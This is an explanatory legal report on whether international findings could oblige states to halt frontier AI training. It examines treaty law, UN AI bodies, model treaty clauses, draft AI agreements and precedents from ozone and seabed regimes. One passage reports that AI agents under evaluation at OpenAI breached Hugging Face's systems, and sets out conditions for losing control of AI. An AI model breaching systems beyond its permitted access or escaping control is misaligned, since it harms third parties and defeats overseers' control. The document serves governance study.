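# When an international finding obliges states to halt AI training, and when it only advises them

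## What a trigger finding is and what it means for one to bind

Frontier AI training is the process by which a developer, usually a private company, makes a model that should match or exceed the most capable existing models. A training run lasts weeks or months, during which thousands of specialised chips adjust the numbers inside the model and its abilities grow. The developer saves intermediate versions and can test each of them, so it can learn a good deal about what the model can do long before the run is over.

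States could agree in advance that training will stop once a model shows a particular dangerous ability, such as designing a new pathogen or breaking into well-defended computer networks without human help. That ability is the capability trigger. A trigger finding is an international body's formal statement that a model has reached it. The halt is the stop to training that should follow, for one run or a whole class of runs, for as long as the agreement provides. Researchers have drafted such agreements, but as of December 2026 none is in force and no international body has the power to order a halt.

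A trigger finding describes a model, and whether anybody must then stop training depends on a separate rule that attaches that duty to the finding. Similarly, when a food laboratory reports salmonella in a batch of chicken, the shop has to clear its shelves only because food law requires it to act on that result. Nearly all of the legal difficulty with trigger findings concerns the rule that creates the duty.

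### How a state comes under a duty

States take on international duties mostly by consenting to them, because no world parliament exists to legislate for them. They usually consent through a treaty, a written agreement between states under international law. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains the standard rules for treaties.

States commonly consent to an important treaty in two steps, signature and ratification. Signature usually does not yet oblige a state to perform the treaty, but the state must not do anything in the meantime that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The government then seeks whatever approval its constitution requires, which is a two-thirds vote of the Senate in the United States and a decision of the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress in China. The state then ratifies the treaty by formally telling the other states that it consents.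 Most treaties also need a minimum number of ratifications before they enter into force.

From then on, Article 26 of the Vienna Convention requires the parties to perform the treaty in good faith. Lawyers call this rule *pacta sunt servanda*, "agreements must be kept". Because of the good-faith requirement, a state obliged to halt a training run could not meet that duty by letting the developer rename the run and start again.

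Under Article 27, a state cannot use its national law as an excuse for failing to perform a treaty. A state that fails to halt training as the treaty requires is therefore in breach even if its statutes give the government no power over private developers. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it. If a state where frontier developers work does not join the agreement, developers there remain as free as before.

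The United States signed the Vienna Convention in 1970 and has never ratified it, but it accepts many of the convention's rules as customary law. Customary rules bind because states generally follow them in the belief that the law requires it. Custom can therefore bind a state to some of a treaty's rules even if the state never ratified the treaty. But custom develops from long practice, and states have no practice of halting AI training in response to an international body's finding.

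States can also consent to decisions in advance. A treaty may create a council, or a regular meeting of the parties, and require the parties to carry out its decisions. Such decisions are binding and, depending on the voting rule, can bind even a state that voted against them, because it accepted this requirement when it ratified the treaty. If the treaty has no such requirement, the body can issue only recommendations. States may lawfully decline to follow these, although the treaty may oblige them to consider a recommendation or explain why they declined.

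A document's title does not settle whether a finding binds states or only advises them. The UN General Assembly, for example, "decides" many things. Its decisions on the UN's own budget bind its members, but the UN Charter allows it only to recommend how governments should behave at home.

### Day 30 of a 120-day run

In a hypothetical case, a private developer in State A begins a 120-day training run. State A has ratified an agreement that defines a capability trigger and creates a treaty body to watch for it. On day 30, with 90 days of training left, the treaty body finds that an intermediate version of the model has reached the trigger.

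A halt can prevent only what the model would have gained in the 90 days between day 30 and day 120. If an appeal, a period for objections or the passage of a statute delays the halt by 60 days, only 30 days of training are left to stop. A 90-day delay leaves none, even if the result is fully binding. An immediate halt would still leave the version from day 30, which already has the dangerous ability, so the agreement would need separate rules on who may store or use it.

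Someone who asks on day 31 whether the finding "binds" is asking three questions: does it bind State A under international law, does any national law bind the developer, and will either of them comply? Here, complying means only acting in line with the finding, whatever the reason.

The answers can come apart in every direction. Suppose the agreement obliges State A to stop the run, but State A never passed an implementing law, that is, national legislation that turns the state's duty into a duty of companies. In many legal systems the developer then breaks no law by training on day 31. State A is in breach towards the other parties from the moment it should have acted, and it may have no lawful means of ending the breach quickly. (Some national courts apply certain treaties directly, without an implementing law, but a developer would be sure to contest whether this was one of them.)

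In the reverse case, a finding can have legal force inside a country without binding the state internationally. The finding is only a recommendation, so State A owes the other parties nothing. But State A's own licensing statute suspends a developer's permission to train whenever the treaty body makes a trigger finding, so the developer must stop under national law.

Compliance is even more loosely tied to whether a finding binds. A developer with no legal duty might stop on day 31 because its staff, insurers or largest customers insist, or because it was short of chips anyway. Another might have duties under every available law and still continue, either in secret or openly because its government wants it to. So a high rate of compliance with a body's rulings is weak evidence that the law produced it, and disobedience does not show that a ruling failed to bind.

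### The UN's panel and dialogue

Two UN bodies deal specifically with AI. The General Assembly established both in August 2025 through one resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote.

The first is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years, and no more than two may share a nationality or affiliation. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to two from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, and their terms run to February 2029. Their task is to synthesise and analyse existing research in one summary report a year, and they may also publish shorter thematic briefs. The report is to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", wording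 close to that used by the UN's climate science panel. The mandate covers only the non-military domain and includes no right to inspect a developer's premises or test an unreleased model, so in the running example the Panel might never see the version from day 30.

The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is an annual meeting of up to two days. It serves as "a platform to discuss international cooperation", and its co-chairs write a summary. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the first session, in Geneva in July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants. The second is due in New York in 2027. Its co-chairs will also consult governments on "common understandings on priority areas", which will feed into a wider UN review of digital cooperation.

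The resolution's verbs show how little the Assembly asks of governments. The Assembly "decides" when the Dialogue meets, "requires" candidates for the Panel to disclose conflicts of interest and "requests" the Secretary-General to provide staff, all of which concern the UN's own affairs. It only "encourages" states to support the two bodies, including with travel money for participants from developing countries.

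The Panel can publish findings, and its preliminary report of 1 July 2026 identified a problem that also faces anyone designing a capability trigger. Policymakers need evidence before they act, but clear evidence may arrive too late to be of use, according to the Panel's press release, quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). One answer is for states to define a trigger in advance, so that they debate what counts as dangerous before the model exists.

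The first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is probably the nearest thing to a trigger finding that any UN body has produced. It covers an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the Panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio names three conditions under which people could lose control of an AI system: it has a goal that conflicts with what people want from it, it is able to act on that goal, and its surroundings leave it room to do so. Bengio says all three came together in a real system. The Panel also finds that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can reliably keep AI agents under control. The brief is still not a trigger finding, because no agreement had set those three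 conditions as a threshold beforehand, and the Panel's conclusion that OpenAI's agents had met them created no duty for any state or company.

Speed would also be a problem. The breach happened in July 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), and the brief came out on 21 September, 52 to 82 days later. If the Panel took as long over an ability that appeared on day 30 of State A's run, its brief would come out between day 82 and day 112. A full annual report might not come out until after the run had ended.

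Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped create both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that the only chance to review them is in 2027 or 2028, and that a review might let them begin work on norms and principles. Member states can propose new resolutions at any time, but the Assembly cannot order a state to stop a training run, so it can hardly give the Panel that power. A power to halt training would have to come from a treaty or from the Security Council, which can issue binding orders and held a briefing on frontier AI risk in September 2026.

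### Proposals for something stronger

On 26 September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, raised the possibility of such a treaty in the UN General Assembly. He said that states "must explore all options", among them "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". These words include no draft text or list of duties, so the headline of Garekar (2026), *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, makes the proposal sound firmer than it was.

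A framework convention is a treaty that sets out principles and creates institutions but leaves most of the hard obligations to later agreements. States adopted the model for such treaties, the UN's climate convention, in 1992, and its first protocol with binding emission targets for industrialised countries entered into force in 2005. An AI convention of this kind could eventually include a body with the power to make trigger findings, but ratifying the convention alone would probably not oblige any state to halt AI training.

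Singapore was not asking for that either. Balakrishnan told the Assembly that it was "too late to call for a halt", given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies that already have frontier models. He called instead for rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on autonomous systems, mechanisms to intervene when they misbehave, and perhaps an institution with some of the functions of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A conditional halt, which takes effect only when a defined ability appears, is narrower than the general pause he ruled out. A state could in principle reject the general pause and still support a conditional halt, though the objection about rivalry and money applies to both.

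Other governments used stronger language. In the same week, more than 20 countries and the European Union signed a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, calling for binding international oversight of frontier models by governments, Garekar reports. The declaration is a political text and does not itself create binding rules. The next step from this group was modest. At a virtual leaders' meeting that Norway and Finland hosted on 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents across borders, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

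### The United States and China

Any halt that left out the United States or China would miss many of the developers it was meant to cover, so the talks between the two countries' presidents matter more than their thin results suggest. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments held a dialogue on AI in September 2026. After a summit in Washington that month, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, though the meeting produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The channel could carry news of a trigger finding from one capital to the other, but it would not oblige either government to act on that news.

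Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump objected that rules might slow innovation, while Xi wanted people to keep control of AI. Trump told reporters that the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). China's official account was that the countries should strengthen communication, prevent security risks and keep AI "always under human control".

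Under international law, two presidents can bind their countries through an oral agreement if the states intend it to create legal duties. But a duty must have some content, and neither side has published anything that indicates what "joint guardrails" would require the two governments to do, or what would happen to a training run already under way.

The most definite claim to come out of Shenzhen is about weapons: the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that both presidents want a human involved in any major military operation, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. Even if that commitment were fully binding, it would govern how armed forces use AI and would not restrict training. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and the unfinished business AsiaOne lists is about tariffs.

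## Treaty wording that turns a finding into a duty

A treaty can connect a trigger finding to a halt in at least four ways. It can let a treaty body advise a halt, require the state to halt or explain why it has not, specify in advance that the finding obliges the state to halt, or let the body order a halt. In the model clauses below, "the Council" is the treaty body that makes trigger findings, and "the Party" is the state where the training run takes place (State A in the running example).

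### Four model clauses

An advice clause might read:

> If the Council finds that a model has reached the capability trigger, it may recommend that the Party halt the training run.

The verb "may" gives the Council a power without imposing a duty on the Party. State A therefore does not breach this clause if it lets the run continue on day 30 or any later day. The World Health Organization's temporary recommendations in health emergencies have this form.

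A halt-or-explain clause asks for more:

> Within three days of a trigger finding, the Party shall either halt the training run or send the Council its written reasons for letting the run continue.

The finding on day 30 gives State A a duty that it must perform by day 33, but it can do so without stopping anything. It breaches that duty if it misses the deadline or gives reasons so empty that they fail the general requirement to perform treaties in good faith, though weak reasons are probably enough to comply. If the drafters want the Council to judge the reasons, the treaty must say so, and it must also say whether the run may continue while the Council deliberates.

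A switch clause puts the duty in the treaty from the start and leaves the Council only the fact-finding:

> The Party shall ensure that no developer in its jurisdiction continues a training run after the Council has found that the model has reached the capability trigger.

State A accepted this duty when it ratified the treaty, and the finding on day 30 activates it. The Council takes no further vote, and State A cannot offer an explanation instead of complying. Governments that would refuse to take orders from an international body might accept this arrangement, because the Council only reports what a model can do. State A could then avoid the duty only by challenging the finding, so a careful draft would specify whether it may do so and whether the training run stays stopped during the challenge.

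The word "ensure" determines what counts as a breach of the switch clause. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea interpreted a state's "responsibility to ensure" that mining companies follow the rules as a duty to make the best possible efforts, not to guarantee success. On that reading, if State A has proper laws and enforces them promptly, it is not in breach when a developer still trains in secret. If the clause used "shall halt" instead, State A would be answerable for the result.

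An order clause gives the Council a choice:

> If the Council finds that the model in a training run has reached the capability trigger, it may order a halt to that run. The Party shall carry out the order within 24 hours of receiving it.

The duty now arises when State A receives the order. The order could come an hour after the finding, three weeks after it, or never, since the Council may decide not to issue one. But the Council can fit the halt to the case, for instance by stopping the run for two weeks while it does more tests. State A is in breach if the run is still going 24 hours after the order arrives. Drafters can easily forget the sentence that requires states to carry out the order, and without it the Council can issue orders that no state has clearly promised to obey.

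All four clauses address only State A, which still has to reach the developer through its own law.

### How lawyers read the verbs

Treaties usually use "shall" to impose an obligation and "should" to encourage. On the last day of the Paris climate conference in December 2015, American negotiators noticed that the final text said developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide targets for cutting emissions. They had expected "should" and feared that a legally binding target would need the Senate's approval. The conference staff changed the word as a technical correction, and governments adopted the agreement that evening.

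In the resolutions of international bodies, "decides" normally signals an intention to bind and "recommends" an intention to advise, while "calls upon" can do either. But no verb alone determines whether a text is binding. For example, a state that loses a dispute in the World Trade Organization must carry out what are called "recommendations and rulings".

The best-known test for such cases comes from the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that hears disputes between states and gives legal advice to UN bodies. The ICJ's *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971* concerned Namibia, which South Africa had governed under a League of Nations mandate. The UN General Assembly ended the mandate in 1966 but had no power to make South Africa leave, so it turned to the Security Council. In 1970 the Security Council declared South Africa's continued presence illegal. It also used the words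 "calls upon" to ask all states to avoid dealings with South Africa inconsistent with that declaration. One objection before the court was that this wording only urged states to act and created no duty.

The court answered that one has to analyse a resolution's language carefully before deciding whether it binds. It said this analysis should consider the terms of the resolution, the discussions that led to it, the UN Charter provisions it invokes, and any other circumstances that help establish its legal consequences. In Article 25 of the Charter, UN members agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions, and an earlier resolution in the same series had expressly recalled that article. The court concluded that the paragraph beginning "Calls upon" was binding. By 11 votes to four, it held that UN members had to recognise that South Africa's presence was illegal and avoid any dealings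 that implied otherwise.

This test helps establish whether a body has used its power to bind, so it applies only if the body has that power. Suppose State A's agreement contains the order clause, and on day 30 the Council "calls upon State A to bring the run to an end". State A's lawyers would argue that "calls upon" is too mild to create a duty. Lawyers for the other parties would cite the order clause and the record of the debate, and the dispute might still be unresolved on day 120. The Council could prevent most of this by writing "orders" and naming the article under which it acts. If the agreement contained only an advice clause, State A would not be bound even by stronger wording.

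The ICJ also held that a binding determination that a situation is illegal carries a duty to end it. This rule does not automatically apply to a trigger finding, because such a finding does not establish that anyone has broken the law.

### What a mere recommendation can require

A state that is free to reject a recommendation may still have duties about how it does so. The ICJ explained this in *Whaling in the Antarctic*, which Australia brought against Japan in 2010.

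The 1946 whaling convention allows a government to license its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", and the moratorium on commercial whaling does not apply to whales killed under such a permit. Japan relied on this exception for its JARPA II programme, whose yearly targets were about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks, according to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 31 March 2014* (2014). The convention's treaty body, the International Whaling Commission (IWC), had adopted resolutions asking governments to consider whether their research could use non-lethal methods. Australia argued that these resolutions narrowed the exception.

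The ICJ thought Australia was overstating the legal significance of the International Whaling Commission (IWC) resolutions. Many had passed without Japan's support, so they could not show that all the parties agreed on what the whaling convention meant. Those that had passed by consensus asked governments only to take non-lethal methods into account. But the court inferred from the parties' duty to cooperate with the IWC and its Scientific Committee that they should give "due regard" to recommendations calling for an assessment of non-lethal methods. Japan accepted that it had to consider the recommendations but insisted they were not binding.

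The court expected evidence of due regard. A judge asked Japan what analysis of non-lethal methods it had done before setting its targets. Japan produced a one-page summary from 1997 of a disagreement among the committee's scientists, and an unpublished paper from 2007 about its previous whaling programme. The court found little analysis in either, and no sign that Japan had considered killing fewer whales and doing more non-lethal research. It found this failure hard to reconcile with the duty of due regard.

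That failure was one of several reasons for the court's decision. The court also criticised the size of the targets, the lack of an end date and the meagre scientific output, and held, by 12 votes to four, that the permits were not "for purposes of scientific research". Without the exception, Japan was in breach of the moratorium and two other binding limits on whaling. Hilary Charlesworth, whom Australia had appointed to the court for this case, went further in *Separate opinion of Judge ad hoc Charlesworth* (2014). She accepted lethal methods only where the research was impossible without them, and also found Japan in breach of the rule on submitting permits for scientific review, which the majority thought Japan had followed.

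If State A had only an advice clause and a general duty to cooperate with the Council, it could lawfully reject the Council's advice on day 31. To be safe, it would need records showing that it had examined the Council's evidence and considered a halt before deciding. This might slow a careless government, but one that studies the advice seriously and then rejects it has done everything the law requires. Enforcement is also slow. The court ruled on JARPA II almost four years after Australia filed its case.

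The court ordered Japan to revoke the existing permits for JARPA II and to grant no more under that programme. Japan complied, and its research ships killed no whales in the Antarctic in the 2014–15 season. The IWC's *Resolution 2014-5* (2014) then adopted the court's view that a proposal for lethal research should analyse the non-lethal alternatives. It also asked governments to issue no new permits until the commission had considered its scientists' review of the programme concerned.

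Japan went ahead with a new programme, with a target of 333 minke whales a year, and sent its fleet south in December 2015, although an expert panel convened by the IWC had found that the plan did not demonstrate a need to kill whales. Two months earlier, Japan had changed the terms on which it accepts the ICJ's jurisdiction to exclude disputes about the living resources of the sea. It left the whaling convention in 2019, stopped whaling in the Antarctic and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

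Japan obeyed the binding order and declined the recommendation, as one would expect from the legal difference between them. But the order covered only one named programme. Australia had also asked the court to prohibit any future permits that were not for research, and the court thought this unnecessary because the convention already forbade such permits. It merely expected Japan to take the judgment's reasoning into account. An order that halted one named training run would likewise not cover the next run.

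### The power to pause in the AI drafts

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its main limit is on the computation used in training. States would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations), slightly less than developers used for models near the frontier in August 2025, and monitor runs above 10²² FLOP. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before its developer trains it.

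Under Article IV, if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the coalition's technical body can order a pause to one training run or a whole class of runs until it considers them safe. Because the order can cover a class, it could close the kind of gap that the JARPA II judgment left. But Article IV does not expressly require anyone to carry out the order, and it does not specify whether the order goes to the state or the developer, or how quickly anyone must act on it. Elsewhere the draft sets exact deadlines, giving a state 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site and 36 hours to acknowledge another state's complaint.

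The other parties could try to fill the gap with Article I, under which each state carries out all the "obligations, measures, and verification arrangements" in the agreement. A pause order is arguably such a measure, so State A would have to enforce it. This is probably the better reading, since an order nobody had to obey would be pointless. State A could still object that Article I covers only measures in the agreement itself, and that no one defined "worrisome" in advance as a capability trigger.

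If it is unclear whether State A had to obey a pause order, it could also be unclear whether the agreement permits an attack on a data centre there. Under Article II, unauthorised AI development that violates the limits in Article IV counts as an attempt to create superintelligence. Article XII allows other states to respond to such an attempt with sabotage or, as a last resort, military action against the hardware.

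The veto in Article III makes the order weaker for some states than for others. Each member of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, can veto any decision of the technical body. According to the commentary, the body can decide rapidly, but its decisions are subject to the veto. This suggests that a pause takes effect at once and ends if a member vetoes it, though Article III sets no deadline for a veto. Article III also does not stop a member from voting in its own case. If State A is the United States, it can lawfully cancel the pause on day 31, whereas France would need the United States or China to cancel it. By contrast, a monitored run cannot begin until inspectors from both the United States and China approve it in writing. Either country can therefore prevent a run from starting, and either can prevent the technical body from stopping it later.

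Article III also contains a less obvious route to a halt. The head of the technical body can lower the FLOP limits immediately if delay would pose a security risk. This works like a switch clause, because each state has already agreed not to permit runs above the limits and to halt any it discovers. It is therefore much clearer here that State A owes the duty. But the change lasts only 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either member can block approval. Without approval, a limit lowered on day 30 would lapse on day 60, with half of the run left. The draft leaves unclear whether a lower limit applies to a run that the inspectors have already approved, and whether a member can use its general veto before the 30 days are over.

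MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, from May 2026, describes the technical body as able to "pause the run if alarmed by its findings". This simplifies the articles. Unless the body controls the chips itself, someone in State A has to switch them off, and the articles do not establish who.

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its drafters warn that they are not well versed in international law, but their wording is in some respects firmer than the later agreement's. In the draft, states "shall not" develop superintelligence, whereas in the later agreement each state "does not" develop it. The later wording is probably still binding, since a treaty can state a duty in the present tense, but a lawyer for State A would ask why "shall" was dropped.

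The website version also has no American or Chinese veto. Its Executive Council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and decides most matters by majority. An urgent change to the FLOP limits again lasts 30 days. After that the Council has 24 hours to seek consensus before it votes, and the United States and China could both lose that vote. The weak point is that the pause order comes from "the ISIA", the proposed International Superintelligence Agency, and the draft does not specify whether the agency's conference of all the parties, its Executive Council or its technical secretariat issues it. The secretariat could act on day 30, while the Council would first have to assemble at least ten members and win a majority. State A could dispute an order from either by arguing that it came from the wrong body.

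*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that relies on AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models in countries such as the United Kingdom and Japan. Its abstract gives an international network of these institutes "authority to pause development if risks are unacceptable", which sounds like an order clause. Its detailed recommendations are closer to a switch clause: if the institutes determine that a model poses unacceptable risk, the states "should ensure" that its development pauses, and the states bear the ultimate responsibility for enforcement. Because the paper offers recommendations, not treaty text, "should" may mean only that a future treaty ought to contain this provision. Even so, "ensure" would leave room for State A to argue that its best efforts were enough.

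Scholefield and colleagues also do not specify whether State A's own institute can make the finding alone, whether a foreign institute can make it against State A's wishes, or whether the network has to vote. The institutes belong to national governments, so if only State A's institute can make the finding, the international finding is in practice a national one. The proposal sets no deadline for the pause either.

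A treaty can avoid most of these problems by leaving out the treaty body. Under the draft in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), each state undertakes to prohibit AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. This wording makes clear who owes the duty and when a developer has crossed the limit, and no council has to issue an order. States would also test emergency plans for stopping a training run before or immediately after it crosses the limit, and would meet at least once a year to review the limit.

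But Miotti's treaty would also have each state prohibit human-level AI regardless of how much computation it uses, and it would be unclear when that prohibition applied. At first, no agency would exist to determine whether a model had reached human level. The states would only have promised to negotiate one, so on day 30 State A would have to judge its own developer's model. A court might eventually overrule State A, as the ICJ overruled Japan on what counted as scientific research, but probably not before day 120.

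## Decisions by treaty bodies that bind without fresh consent

An order clause gives a treaty body a delegated decision power, the authority to create or change duties without a new ratification. Governments seldom accept such a power, and when they do, they usually set close limits on it.

### Why states delegate

Ratification is often too slow for the facts a treaty has to deal with. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its parties changed it in two ways at a meeting in London in June 1990. They used an "adjustment", which needs no ratification, to tighten the limits on chemicals the protocol already covered. It took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). They also added new chemicals through an amendment, which did need ratification.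 The amendment took effect 17 months after the adjustment, and only for states that had ratified it. Three years after the London meeting, 65 parties had done so, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993).

Delegation also lets governments commit themselves before they know whom a decision will hurt. On day 30, State A has strong reasons to let its own developer continue. Some years earlier, when nobody knew whose model would reach the capability trigger first, it might have preferred a rule that stopped everyone. Early commitment works less well if one state already expects its developers to reach the trigger first.

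A government that delegates power to a treaty body will want to know how far that power goes. Suppose State A's negotiators accept an order clause on conditions. The Council may stop training runs but not restrict models already in use. To issue an order, it needs test results from an independent laboratory and the votes of two-thirds of its members. The order lapses after 60 days unless the Council renews it, and State A can ask a tribunal to review it. Each condition narrows the power State A gives away and gives its lawyers a possible ground for contesting an order.

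### The ozone adjustment, step by step

Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol sets out the adjustment procedure. The current text is in *Article 2*, from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). At least every four years, the parties must assess whether the controls are adequate, using reports from expert panels, and they must base any adjustment on these assessments.

The secretariat must send a proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. At the meeting, the parties must make "every effort" to reach consensus and may vote only as a last resort. To pass a vote, an adjustment needs the support of two-thirds of the parties present and voting. That two-thirds must include a majority of the developing countries to which the protocol gives extra time and a majority of the other parties, so neither group can impose an adjustment on the other.

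The double majority replaced a rule that favoured the large users of the chemicals. Under the 1987 text, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption, so a few big consumers could have blocked an adjustment that nearly every other country wanted. The London amendment gave developing countries, which consumed little, the power to block adjustments too.

Once the parties adopt an adjustment, it binds all of them, including those that voted against it or were absent. The depositary, the official who keeps the treaty's records, notifies every party, and the adjustment takes effect six months after that notice unless the decision sets another date. Article 2(9) does not let a party reject an adjustment and stay in the protocol on the old terms.

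UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments adopted at seven meetings, in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007 and 2018. The parties appear to have reached consensus each time. The voting rule may still have helped, since a lone objector has less reason to hold out if it knows it can be outvoted.

The 1987 text required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. The 1990 adjustment changed that to a complete phase-out by 2000, and the 1992 adjustment brought the date forward to 1996. A state that had ratified a 50 per cent cut was therefore bound to reach zero without ratifying anything further.

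Adding a new chemical to the protocol requires an amendment under Article 2(10), not an adjustment, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. The parties had to use this slower process when they agreed in 2016 to control HFCs, coolants that had replaced many of the older chemicals but are powerful greenhouse gases. The United States did not ratify that amendment until 2022.

An AI agreement that copied Article 2(9) could not stop State A's run. If the treaty body circulated a proposal on day 30, the parties would have to wait six months, until about day 212, to adopt it, and the run would have ended three months earlier. State A's duty would begin another six months later, around day 395, unless the decision set a different date.

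The procedure would be more useful between training runs. The parties could, for example, lower the hacking-test score at which a model reaches the capability trigger. But if the drafters also copied the distinction between adjustments and amendments, a treaty that covered pathogens and hacking would need new ratifications before it covered a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers. Developers often find unplanned abilities in their models, so this limit would probably matter more for AI than it has for chemicals.

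### Emergency orders on the seabed

The International Seabed Authority has the existing power closest to a power to halt AI training. It controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, which the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea calls "the Area". Private companies may explore there if they have a contract with the Authority and are sponsored by a state that is party to the convention.

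Under Article 165(2)(k) of the convention, the Authority's Legal and Technical Commission, a body of experts, can recommend an emergency order to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. The Authority's Council of 36 states must consider the recommendation "on a priority basis". Under Article 162(2)(w) the Council can then issue the order, which may suspend a company's operations.

Such an order binds the company directly, because anyone who applies for a contract must undertake to obey the decisions of the Authority's organs. The contractor must therefore stop even if its sponsoring state has not passed an implementing law. Disputes over seabed mining go to a special part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), called the Seabed Disputes Chamber. In July 2026 the chamber explained that the Authority has this power because a contractor's right to explore is "derivative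 of, and inseparable from" the convention's own rules (*Case concerning an inquiry by the International Seabed Authority*, 2026). AI developers, by contrast, need no international body's permission to train a model. An agreement could copy the seabed system only if states first made training, or the supply of chips, depend on an international licence.

The convention's original voting rules, reproduced in IMOA's *Section 4. The Authority*, made an emergency order hard to keep in force. Three-quarters of the Council members voting could issue one, provided they also made up a majority of the whole Council. It then bound for at most 30 days unless the Council confirmed it by consensus, meaning that no member formally objected. If a member did object, the Council's president had to set up a conciliation committee. The time limits for that process add up to as much as 31 days, so an order could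 expire while the committee was still looking for a compromise. (MIRI's draft AI agreement has a similar weakness in its 30-day limit on urgent changes.)

The 30-day limit was never used. Industrialised states objected to much of the convention's part on the seabed, and the United Nations General Assembly adopted an agreement that rewrote that part before the convention entered into force in 1994. The agreement sets aside the paragraph that contained both the three-quarters vote and the 30-day limit. The Council must now seek consensus first, and if that fails, it may decide by two-thirds of those voting. Emergency orders no longer have a fixed time limit.

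In exchange, the 1994 agreement created a new way to block orders. It divides much of the Council into four chambers, and a majority in any one of them can defeat a decision. Three of the chambers have only four members each: large consumers of the metals, large exporters of them, and large investors in seabed mining. Three investor states can therefore defeat a suspension that the other 33 Council members support. If an AI treaty gave a chamber of four to the states with the most advanced developers, State A could block a halt with the help of two others, which might have training runs of their own to protect.

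The Council meets only a few times a year and would often act too late on its own. Under Regulation 33 of the International Seabed Authority's rules for companies exploring for metal-rich nodules, revised in 2013, the Secretary-General therefore takes temporary measures as soon as an incident threatens serious harm. These last for up to 90 days or until the Council decides what to do. If a contractor does not promptly obey an emergency order, the Council must take practical steps to prevent the harm or arrange for others to do so. Before testing its mining equipment, a contractor must also guarantee that it has the money and technical means to comply with such orders. For AI, the equivalent might be a standing arrangement with the owner of the data centre to cut the power.

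The Authority still lacks agreed numerical thresholds for environmental harm, which its commission is now developing. In July 2026 the African Group of states asked for thresholds with "mandatory responses", including the suspension of mining where relevant, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). That would move the system from an order clause towards a switch clause, because crossing a threshold would itself require a response.

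### A protest in the Pacific

The Council appears never to have issued an emergency order. Nobody has yet mined the Area commercially, so the Council has had little to suspend. The Secretary-General did use Regulation 33 in November 2023, but to protect a mining company from protesters.

Greenpeace activists had boarded the *MV Coco*, a ship working for Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a contractor exploring the Pacific seabed. NORI first complained to the International Seabed Authority on 25 November. Two days later the Secretary-General called on the protesters to stay 500 metres from the ship and on both sides to cooperate in getting the boarders off safely (International Seabed Authority, *The Secretary-General of the ISA takes immediate measures*, 2023). Greenpeace replied that the Authority had no power over it and refused to comply.

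NORI had meanwhile gone to a court in Amsterdam, where Greenpeace has its headquarters. On 30 November the court ordered the activists off the ship, and they climbed down the same day. The court refused to impose the 500-metre distance, and Greenpeace reports that the judge described the Secretary-General's call for it as "not an enforceable measure". The protest continued at sea until 4 December.

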